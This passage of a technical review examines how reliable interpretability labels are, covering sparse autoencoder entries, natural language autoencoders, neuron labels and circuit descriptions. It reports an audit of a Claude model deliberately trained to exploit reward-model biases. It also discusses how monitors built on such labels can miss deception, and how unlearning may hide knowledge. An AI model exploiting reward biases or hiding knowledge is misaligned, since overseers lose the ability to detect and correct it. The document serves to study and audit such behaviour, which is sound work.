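Some of the unshared entries were meaningful. One had the label "abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", which predicted its activity well (a score of 0.87 out of 1), but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Shared entries had better labels on average. Agreement also depended on the SAE's design. ReLU SAEs agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs did, and earlier researchers had found over 90% agreement for smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2. Larger dictionaries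 agreed less, which gives reason to doubt that a big enough SAE would converge on the model's true features.

A missing match doesn't necessarily mean that the second SAE has missed any information. Suppose one dictionary contains the three axes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another contains

(0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67) and (0.67, −0.33, 0.67)

These three directions are also perpendicular, and they span the same space. But no entry in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.67 with any entry in the other, so with a threshold of 0.7 the two dictionaries would have no matching entries. Bhalla and colleagues expect this mismatch for curved concepts.

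Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, looked for this pattern with 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2. For each entry they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a similar direction. On average 75% did, but the average hides two groups, with many entries recurring almost every time and a smaller number almost never. (The figure isn't comparable with 42%, because the model, layer and dictionary size differ and they compared only decoder directions.)

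Removing stable entries damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries were active less often, and their labels more often described surface details. For example, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their labels, compared with 11.3% of the stable entries' labels. GPT-5 classified entries as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their labels alone.

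The unstable entries also concentrated in a region of the space that was similar for every seed. By one measure, this region covers roughly 60% of the dimensions, so two such regions would overlap considerably by chance. A classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable entries from their directions did almost as well on another SAE's entries, which is better evidence that the region is shared. SAEs trained from different seeds therefore seem to differ mainly in how they divide part of the space, and a label from that part applies only to the dictionary it came from.

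### Changing the size of the dictionary

Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along six perpendicular directions. A small SAE can use six entries. A larger one can have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". If blue and square are both present at strength 1, the small SAE needs two entries with a total strength of 2. The larger SAE can use one entry pointing halfway between the two directions, with a strength of 1.41. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, but the sparsity penalty is lower for "blue square", even though the network stores colour and shape separately.

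Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) give the example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, where they test whether real SAEs behave this way. They trained eight SAEs with 768 to 98,304 entries on one layer of GPT-2 small, then moved entries from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. An entry that reduced the smaller SAE's error carried information that SAE lacked, while an entry that increased the error carried information it already had in another form.

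Of the larger SAE's 1,536 entries, 657 had no close match in the 768-entry SAE, and adding these to the smaller SAE usually reduced its error. One of them was active on the phrase "make sure". On texts where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than on other texts, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and its lack of a "make sure" entry was not evidence about what GPT-2 represents.

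Leask and colleagues tested whether the entries in a large dictionary are combinations of simpler features by training a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 entries, called meta-latents, and used about four of them to describe each direction. An entry for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, electricity, German and words beginning with a capital E. The meta-latents for a rugby entry included sports, Ireland and words beginning with R.

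The meta-latents resembled the entries of an ordinary SAE about the size of the meta-SAE, as expected if large dictionaries contain combinations of the entries in small ones. Given the labels of an entry's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked that entry's label out of five 73% of the time. However, GPT-4o-mini had also written the labels, and the meta-latents explained only 55% of the variance in the entries' directions, so the Einstein entry may contain something its meta-latents miss. The meta-latents are also not the true units of the model the SAE was trained on, since they depend on the size someone chose for the meta-SAE.

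### Absorption

The SAE needs extra entries for blue squares because blue circles and red squares also exist. If one concept always comes with another, the SAE can get the same saving without extra entries. For example, "snake" always starts with S. Let (1, 0) be the direction for "starts with S" and (0, 1) the direction for everything else about snakes. The table compares a dictionary that uses these two directions with one whose second entry is (0.71, 0.71).

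| Word | Activation | Strengths with separate entries | Total | Strengths with a merged "snake" entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | (1, 0) | S: 1, snake: 0 | 1 | S: 1, snake: 0 | 1 |
| snake | (1, 1) | S: 1, snake: 1 | 2 | S: 0, snake: 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct both words exactly. The second has a lower penalty, so training favors it. Its encoder can keep the S entry off for "snake" by using the vector (1, −1), which gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "snake". Anyone who looked at the S entry's strongest examples would label it "starts with S" and would have no reason to suspect that "snake" is an exception.

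Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect absorption and reproduced it with artificial data. They gave a four-entry SAE four perpendicular features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only together with another, the more general feature's entry stopped responding whenever the specific one was present. The features were still linear and sparse, so this failure can occur without curved or other exotic encodings.

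They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B, using prompts that ask for a word's first letter. In a published SAE for layer 3, entry 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most such words but not on "short", although a linear probe detected that word's first letter and the model could output it correctly. Entry 1085 was active on "short" instead.

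Two ablations showed that entry 1085 carried the missing information in its component along the probe's "starts with S" direction. Removing the entry's whole contribution greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but removing only what remained after subtracting that direction had no significant effect. Entry 1085's cosine similarity with the direction was only about a fifth of the main entry's, but it activated about five times as strongly on "short" as the main entry usually did, so it contributed a similar amount.

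Chanin and colleagues detected absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, which are otherwise attractive because they give more specific labels. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it counts only cases where the main entry is inactive and one other entry clearly dominates. The measure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because after that layer the attention heads have copied the spelling information to another position.

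Absorption would also explain why Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script entry misses some uses of "al-", but the gap alone doesn't prove it. An entry's top examples can show that it responds to a concept, but not that it responds whenever the concept is present, so a "deception" entry used as an alarm could miss some cases of deception.

### Labels from an untrained network

If labels describe what a model has learned, they should be worse for a model that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labeled 100 entries per SAE, then read texts with certain words highlighted and judged from each label whether the highlighting matched where the entry was actually active.

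For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. Scores were close to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random vector. The gap between trained and random networks was wider for the smaller models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer.

The labels from the random networks can be accurate. Random layers still turn every "dog" into roughly similar activations, so an SAE can find an entry that is active only on "dog". The label "dog" then correctly describes the text, but not anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that the number of distinct tokens each entry responded to grew with depth in the trained models, while entries in the random ones stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high average label score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found learned concepts,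 and an entry that responds to many different expressions of one idea is better evidence.

Other quality scores are no more reliable. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) compared 27 combinations of SAE design, vision model and image collection. They captioned each image's patches, had a language model infer a label for each entry from the captions and activations, and measured how well the label predicted that entry's activity on other images. The average correlation between predicted and real activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, although nearly every SAE reproduced over 90% of the variance in the activations.

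These label scores didn't correlate strongly with any other measure, including one designed to detect entries with a single meaning. Among the standard scores, sparser SAEs tended to have dictionaries whose directions overlapped more, although the usual theory expects sparse entries to go with nearly perpendicular directions. The low label scores are harder to interpret because the captions discard visual detail, so a good entry for a texture could get a bad score. The method's scores agreed fairly well with those of 16 people (a correlation of 0.62), but this check covered only two entries and 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The experiment is a good reason to distrust any single quality score, but it is weaker evidence on whether vision models represent concepts linearly.

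### Evidence that doesn't come from the dictionary alone

Most of these results concern whole dictionaries, and a particular label can be much better supported than the average one. An intervention can confirm that an entry affects the output as its label predicts. Training other SAEs can show whether the entry recurs, as the stable entries in GPT-2 did. Recurrence has to be checked directly because two SAEs can perform alike without containing the same entries (*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders: Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*, 2026).

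A label has even stronger support if a method without a dictionary arrives at it too. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed such a method at Anthropic and describe it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) represents an activation as ordinary text instead of a list of feature strengths. One copy of the model writes a description of the activation, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. The researchers train both copies to make the reconstruction accurate, and the NLAs they tested explained 60–80% of the variance.

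This objective doesn't limit the description to a fixed vocabulary or require concepts to be directions. It also doesn't require the text to be true or readable. To get readable text, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. Some early runs without this step produced gibberish.

The descriptions seem to capture something the model uses. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", the NLA's description included a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. In another test, they changed "reward" to "penalty" in descriptions of a prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the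 model more often gave the odd number the user had asked for.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues generally found strong agreement between these descriptions and SAE entries, though they say the agreement is hard to measure precisely, because the descriptions are more specific than the entries. In one case, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum, but Claude reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A circuit built from SAE entries supported this, because entries for "ends with 91" were already active while Claude read the question.

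Agreement on such a specific and unexpected point is good evidence, much stronger than agreement on a text's general topic, because a language model can guess a plausible topic. NLAs also often make false claims about the text, such as naming a king it never mentions, and their themes are more reliable than their details. NLAs and SAEs aren't fully independent either, because both learn by reconstructing the same activations.

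NLAs have been more useful for finding concepts that an SAE's dictionary lacks. The researchers took a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had trained to exploit supposed biases in the reward models used to train chatbots, such as by adding chocolate to recipes. They trained an SAE and an NLA on general text that didn't mention these biases. The SAE had entries for individual habits, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. The NLA's descriptions mentioned that idea and sometimes named the fictional study the model had learned it from.

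An auditor with only the SAE might have concluded that the model had no such concept. In earlier research, automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on documents about the biases, so the missing entry was due to the SAE's training data. The NLA had the advantage of starting as a copy of the altered model, which already contained some information about the biases. However, an NLA for a later layer didn't mention reward models at all.

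### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known SAE label, "Golden Gate Bridge", comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a study of SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature with this label is active on mentions of the bridge in English and, according to Anthropic, on mentions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek and on pictures of the bridge. When the researchers raised the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge.

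These observations remain valid. They also answer the objection from untrained networks, because random weights would not be expected to produce similar activations for the bridge's Greek name and a photograph of it. It is reasonable to conclude that Claude 3 Sonnet had learned a representation that linked different references to the bridge, and that a direction close to this entry could influence what it wrote.

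We are less certain how Claude uses the direction in ordinary text. Ten times the normal maximum is far outside the range that later layers usually receive, and Hewitt's experiments showed that a vector's effect can change with its length. A better test would remove the entry's contribution from Claude's activations on texts about the bridge and check whether Claude then gets facts about the bridge wrong. Even this test could miss the entry's effect if other parts of the model carry the same information.

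The claim that this entry is *the* Golden Gate Bridge feature, a basic unit of Claude's thought, does not survive. A smaller dictionary might represent the bridge with entries for San Francisco, bridges and landmarks, just as GPT-2's Einstein entry breaks down into components for scientists and fame. A larger one might have separate entries for the bridge in fog and the bridge in films, or an entry for a particular suspension cable that also represents the bridge, leaving the main entry inactive. Claude may therefore be representing the bridge even when the main entry is inactive.

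### Existence, counts and absence

The same reasoning gives different results for different kinds of claim.

| Claim based on an SAE | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a direction that responds to X and pushes the output towards X | Stands, if an intervention confirms it | Another dictionary may divide the space differently, but the direction keeps its effect |
| This entry means X | Narrowed | It may respond mostly to X and still miss many cases |
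| Good label scores show that the SAE found learned concepts | Withdrawn | Random networks can score about as well |
| The model has *n* features | Withdrawn | The researcher chose the size of the dictionary |
| The dictionary lists all the model's features | Withdrawn | Other seeds and sizes give informative entries that it lacks |
| The model has no feature for X | Withdrawn | The entry may be missing because of the SAE's size, seed, design or training data |
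| The model's features fall into these families | Reinterpreted | The families describe one dictionary, and they split or merge at another size |

Anthropic announced that it had found "millions of concepts" in Claude 3 Sonnet. The SAE did have millions of entries, and many had sensible labels, but an SAE of another size would have given a different number. Taxonomies of features also depend on the SAE. One Gemma SAE has two entries for "starts with L", one for capitals and one for small letters, so a family tree of letter features based on it would include a split that the SAE introduced.

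The failure of completeness matters most for safety. Paulo and Belrose recount that some researchers hoped to verify claims such as "this model will never lie" by listing all of a model's features. That requires the list to have no gaps. Researchers who find no entry for deception can still report that result for their dictionary, then look for the concept with a probe, an NLA and a few more SAEs. If none of these finds it, its absence is more credible, but only for the layers and texts they tested.

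## Labels for individual neurons

A neuron is part of the network, so unlike an SAE entry, it doesn't depend on a choice of seed or dictionary size. Neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, is the same unit for everyone who downloads the model. Most researchers still moved away from studying neurons because a typical neuron seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In October and November 2026, several researchers argued that the field had misread the evidence for this mixing.

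### The evidence against neurons

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) describes the two best-known cases, both from the image model InceptionV1. In one, neuron 4e:55 responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In the other, a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons.

Individual neurons seemed harder to label in language models. In the one-layer transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, one neuron was active for academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They rated neurons on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an automated project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its least strict measure.

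The labels that researchers did produce could be unreliable. In 2021, Bolukbasi and co-authors found that a neuron's explanation can change with the dataset that supplies its examples. This could happen with a neuron that Cammarata describes, which is most active on passages about the Titanic and more weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines. Someone who searched only engineering manuals might miss the Titanic and label the neuron "steam engines".

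Researchers mostly attributed this to superposition. If concepts share a neuron only because they rarely occur together, many other combinations would have worked almost as well, so researchers learn very little from the combination in a particular neuron. In that case, they have to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

### The image-model cases re-examined

Cammarata now rejects this explanation in an informal essay that presents its main idea as a working hypothesis. Part of the problem was feature visualisation, the method used to find out what a neuron detects. It starts from a meaningless image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026) explains that the procedure can take shortcuts, adding whiskers and fur even when the neuron detects something else, because InceptionV1's training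 images include many cats and dogs.

Cammarata's team constrained the procedure to follow the activations that real images produce, and also looked for images that lower the neuron's value. With this method, they labeled neuron 4e:55 a detector of V shapes. Pointed fox faces, flames and the V-shaped jets of a fireboat raise its value, while round faces, balls and wheels lower it. The new label covers cases that "cat faces and car fronts" doesn't predict, such as the fireboat, and it explains why one part of a car raises the value and another lowers it. But people can find a V in a lot of pictures. In a fairer test, someone would predict the neuron's response to new images from the label alone, and do the same with labels for random directions.

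The "dog neurons" turned out to detect objects that face the camera and have matching left and right sides. According to 高, the team traced gradients through the circuit and ablated parts of it, and found that the car signal passes through these neurons to both the car and the dog classification circuits. Cammarata found no later neuron that recovers the car from their combination. This doesn't rule out a circuit elsewhere that does so, but this was the only example in *Zoom In*, and Cammarata knows of no second published circuit with the right shape.

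The strongest evidence that the mixtures aren't caused by a shortage of neurons comes from retraining. Cammarata gave InceptionV1 newer architectural features that help deep layers learn, without changing its size or training data, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also generally easy to interpret. In a small version, one neuron responds to many kinds of car, while larger versions have separate neurons for specific kinds.

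In a more extreme test that 高 describes, Cammarata cut a layer of 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The layer has no residual stream, so information couldn't bypass it. All ten neurons had clear meanings, but these were broader than those in the original layer. For example, a "curves and rings" neuron replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This test is less decisive than the 48-fold reduction suggests. In the toy networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, superposition appeared only when features were usually absent. Almost every photograph contains curves, so superposition might also predict ten broad neurons. The versions of different sizes are better evidence because they include concepts, such as cars, that are missing from most images.

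When Cammarata retrains InceptionV1 with its original architecture, the deep layers are again hard to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to an ordinary failure of learning, in which neurons come to respond too broadly, including to neighbouring concepts.

### Recursive generalisation

Cammarata calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation. A neuron first detects one pattern and, as training continues, extends to related patterns, then to patterns related to those. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

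Each step from one pattern to the next can be reasonable even if the first and last patterns have nothing in common. Suppose three patterns have the directions (1, 0), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). Each neighbouring pair has a cosine of 0.71, but the cosine between the first and the last is 0. Someone who sees only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic.

This explanation could easily become too flexible, because an imaginative person can connect almost any two concepts through a few intermediate ones. Researchers can test it by saving copies of the model during training. If the explanation is right, "diy" should activate the neuron earlier in training than "do it yourself" does. Cammarata has watched neurons develop during training and reports that the pattern holds everywhere examined so far.

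Recursive generalisation explains why concepts share a neuron but doesn't separate them. A monitor that used the neuron to detect the sound "iy" would give a false alarm at "do it yourself", whether the concepts came to share the neuron gradually or were packed into it arbitrarily. But a researcher who knows how this happened can look for further branches near the known ones.

### Counting poles

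Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% have two related functions, and Cammarata's team doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. The neurons described earlier apply a simple function to one weighted sum. Many newer models use SwiGLU neurons, which compute two weighted sums of the residual stream *h* and multiply them:

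activation = SiLU(*g* · *h*) × (*u* · *h*), where SiLU(*z*) = *z* × σ(*z*)

The first factor, called the gate, is large when *g* · *h* is positive and close to zero when *g* · *h* is strongly negative. The second factor can have either sign.

| Gate sum *g* · *h* | Second sum *u* · *h* | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | 0.3 |

The neuron multiplies a fixed vector *w* by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. In the first row it adds 5.7*w*, and in the second it adds −5.7*w*. The inputs that produce positive activations may be unrelated to those that produce negative ones, so Cammarata treats each sign as a separate unit.

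The 90% figure is the share of poles that pass the test, not the share of neurons that have one meaning. A neuron with a different meaning on each pole has two meanings, but it counts as two successes. If 10% of poles fail the test independently of one another, 19% of neurons have at least one failing pole.

The figure also depends on whether the researcher counts weak activations. A neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly for MAGA hats and people connected with Trump. The researcher has to judge whether responding to these serves the same function, and whether the same idiom in two languages counts as one concept. Counting only strong activations, in smaller samples, Cammarata estimates that closer to 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. Cammarata advises against relying on any single score and considers it more important to know why things share a neuron.

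Labeling errors can also make a neuron's functions seem less related than they are. An automated tool reported that the Titanic neuron had unrelated functions, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it examined only the preceding text.

### Ablating weak activations and predicting strong ones

The companion paper by Tigges and colleagues replaces some of these judgements with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. Each layer also has a shared expert, which processes every token.

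The first experiment tested whether the many weak activations together matter to the model's predictions. The researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the selected experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. The weak activations therefore contributed little on these texts, which makes labels that cover only strong activations more useful.

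Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output. They grouped similar patterns into modes, one for each computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that affected the output far more than the rest. For example, one neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

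Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, and a second model used these descriptions in three tests:

- It predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, compared with random text.
- It simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token, which recovered 73% of the damage from removing the neuron, as a share of the damage that could be restored. If removal raised the loss by 0.10 and a perfect simulation could undo 0.08 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.058.
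- It wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% result is the least impressive of the three, because random text is easy to rule out. A description as vague as "American places" would separate passages about Colorado from random text almost as well as "Colorado" would. The simulation test is harder, because it requires predicting how strongly the neuron activates at each token. The third test is also good evidence, because a wrong description is unlikely to help anyone write a text that activates the neuron more strongly than anything in the corpus.

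### Objections to the sparsity result

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep for each token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four families of ordinary, non-expert models, from 1.4-fold in Granite to 20.5-fold in Gemma 3.

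Nobody can read 286,000 labels to explain one token, so "sparse" in Tigges and colleagues' sense doesn't mean "simple enough to understand", and the difference between the two grows with model size. The claim that each neuron has one main job could still be true, because a model can use a very large number of simple parts.

The 92.2% figure also excludes the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left unchanged. When its neurons are counted, their procedure keeps about 18% of active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit.

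Part of the apparent neatness may come from the router. When inneratom-ai measured an expert's neurons on the tokens that the router sends to that expert, the neurons looked unusually selective. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when an ordinary clustering method grouped the tokens instead. The router in Tigges and colleagues' model sorts tokens less by what they are, so this explanation may not apply to it. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% claim.

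Whether a 2.9% rise in loss is small depends on the comparison. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable, and the remaining 0.3 shrinks in proportion to training compute to the power −0.15. A 2.9% rise adds 0.058 to the reducible part, which is equivalent to training with about 30% of the compute. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) used this kind of comparison to criticize SAEs. Inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a single layer usually reduced a model's performance to that of a model trained with less than a tenth of the compute.

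An average can also hide large failures. An average increase of 2.9% in loss could mean that the loss is 2.9% higher on every token, or that it is twice as high on 2.9% of tokens and unchanged on the rest. The rare failures might be the cases that matter most for safety. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) therefore asks what texts Tigges and colleagues used, and proposes testing their methods on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt. Bolukbasi and co-authors' 2021 result is a good reason to run these tests, since a label that works on one dataset may not work on another.

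### Reading what a neuron adds

Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues still rely partly on the texts that activate a neuron. Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, focus on the vector *w* that the neuron adds to the residual stream. They interpret *w* with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

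The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the words the model is likely to produce, at that position or later. For each layer, the researchers compute a matrix

*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, position *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, position *t*)

over 1,000 prompts, all positions *t*, and all positions *t*′ from *t* onwards. The derivative shows how the final vector changes when the earlier one changes slightly. Multiplying *Jw* by the model's output matrix then gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores describe what the neuron's positive pole promotes, and those with the lowest scores describe what the negative pole promotes.

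Averaging measures the general effect of a small step along *w*, which can differ from its effect in any one context. If the step raises the logit of "John" by 0.8 in one context and 0.4 in another, the average is 0.6, so "John" ranks high. If it raises the logit of "bank" by 0.5 in one context and lowers it by 0.5 in the other, the average is zero and "bank" doesn't appear.

Using this method, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The count depends on whether polysemanticity is defined by a neuron's inputs or by its output. For example, neuron 2,760 adds "John" for both a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer, so it is polysemantic under the first definition but not the second.

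The new definition makes the test easier to pass, because each pole of a neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, however varied its inputs are. A neuron can fail only if that vector promotes unrelated concepts. Many neurons could have failed this way, so the 1% result is informative, but it doesn't contradict the older observation about inputs. *NeuronScope* (2026), which judges neurons by the texts that activate them, still finds many polysemantic neurons in language models and gives each one several descriptions.

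The better definition depends on the use. Explaining why a model wrote "John" requires a definition based on the neuron's effect on the output, but building an alarm for discussions of password cracking requires one based on the inputs that activate it. An alarm based on this neuron would also go off by mistake on Bible study text.

### What a linear lens can miss

The J-lens replaces all the later layers with one matrix, so the 1% result depends on linearity much more than the older labels did. The matrix describes small changes, but a strong activation is a large one, and Hewitt's experiments showed that a vector can have different effects at different lengths. Shone and Dunlap also test their interpretations by switching neurons off, which doesn't depend on the lens. Such tests are necessary because a lens's output is only "maybe causally relevant", according to *the logit lens zoo* (mischief,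 2026), a guide to the tool's many variants.

In its basic form, the lens can also label only concepts that correspond to single tokens. There might be no such token for the output of a neuron that helps move Claude's character count along its curve. A single token can also stand for several concepts, so a neuron that promotes "bank" for both rivers and money would seem to contribute only one. "John" is a mild case of this, since the tool and the apostle share little except the name.

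The readings are also noisy and mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the model's layers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. An improved version, the J++ lens, groups similar activations, computes a matrix for each group, and combines the matrices with learned weights that mostly discard the bad groups. It reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but it is still a single linear map at each layer. Repeating Shone and Dunlap's count with the J++ lens would show how much the 1% depends on noise in the original lens, but not how much it depends on linearity.

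### Layers and facts

Shone and Dunlap also tested the objection that representations change from layer to layer, so that a neuron's label in one layer would mean nothing in another. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. This is somewhat surprising, because the J-lens was designed to correct for changes between layers that an older tool, the logit lens, ignores. The result is consistent with the need for that correction if the changes are mostly in the early layers or are too small to alter a neuron's main effect.

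The other objection was that facts are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirm that you usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. However, these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still see how the model recalls it.

This also suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without giving any neuron unrelated meanings. Each fact could use a group of neurons that represent related concepts, and the same neuron could contribute to many facts. A hundred neurons can form 161,700 different groups of three.

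### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Neuron labels can help people choose neurons that detect harmful text. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions and their J-lens readings. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Because the neurons need no training data, they could be useful when nobody has collected examples.

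The neurons' output vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Successful steering alone doesn't show that a vector represents a concept. But the model itself adds these vectors to the residual stream when it processes ordinary text, so steering with them within a neuron's normal range is less likely to produce an effect that never occurs naturally than steering with vectors learned by gradient descent.

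Shone and Dunlap also compared neurons before and after fine-tuning, and found that the neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in altered models. In another case, they studied "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped show how it was hidden.

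Neurons can also be parts of a larger explanation. Arora and colleagues found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used the neurons to trace circuits.

### Superposition and the old labels

These results don't rule out superposition in language models. Linsefors expects it in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because correcting the errors from having it in both places is probably not worthwhile. The new evidence on neurons fits this view, but it also fits models in which superposition affects a small minority of neurons or mainly affects weak activations.

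| Claim | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The car circuit in InceptionV1 is an example of superposition | Reinterpreted | No later neuron recovers the car from the supposed dog neurons |
| Neurons mix unrelated concepts because networks run out of neurons | Withdrawn as a general explanation | A better architecture removed the mixtures from InceptionV1's last layer without adding neurons |
| The residual stream stores overlapping directions | Stands | The new studies concern neurons, and many more neurons write to the stream than it has dimensions |
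| The median neuron in a one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 | Stands | It is a rating of one small model, and the new results come from others |
| Neurons are uninterpretable | Withdrawn | Short descriptions predict and simulate the strong activations of neurons in a large model |
| "This neuron detects X" | Narrowed | The label describes the strongest examples in one dataset, often for one pole, and may miss what the neuron adds |

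The last row affects a large amount of published work. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and automated metrics rated the descriptions about as good as a human expert's. But the description of neuron 2,760 doesn't mention "John". The description may be correct about the texts that activate the neuron and still leave out what the neuron contributes to the output.

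Some labels based on inputs have support beyond top examples. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identifies first-layer neurons in GPT-2 small largely from the model's weights, including one that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, so these labels depend less on which texts were in a dataset. When a label is based only on top examples, a researcher can check the weaker activations, the other pole and the output vector before relying on it.

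## Circuit descriptions

A circuit description explains how several parts of a network produce a behaviour together, whereas a neuron label describes only one part. Circuit descriptions usually combine three kinds of claim, which the table illustrates with GPT-2 small's circuit for the Mary-and-John task.

| Claim | Example | Usual evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component: which parts matter | 26 attention heads do most of the work | Ablating or patching the parts | These are sensible parts, and the ablation is a fair way to remove them |
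| Message: what passes between them | Some heads pass on the fact that "John" has occurred twice | Labels, probes and swaps | Each unit has one meaning, or the information lies along a known direction |
| Algorithm: what procedure they carry out | Find the repeated name, discount it and copy the other one | Interventions with the results the procedure predicts | The messages are right, and there are limits on how the procedure may be matched to the network |

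Claims about components depend on the fewest assumptions, although claims about neurons or dictionary entries also depend on the choice of basis. Claims about algorithms depend on the most assumptions, and the results on alignment maps showed that several algorithms can fit the same network.

### Faithfulness scores

Researchers usually support a component claim with a faithfulness score. They leave the circuit alone, ablate everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Arora and colleagues use the formula

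faithfulness = (circuit only − everything ablated) ÷ (whole model − everything ablated)

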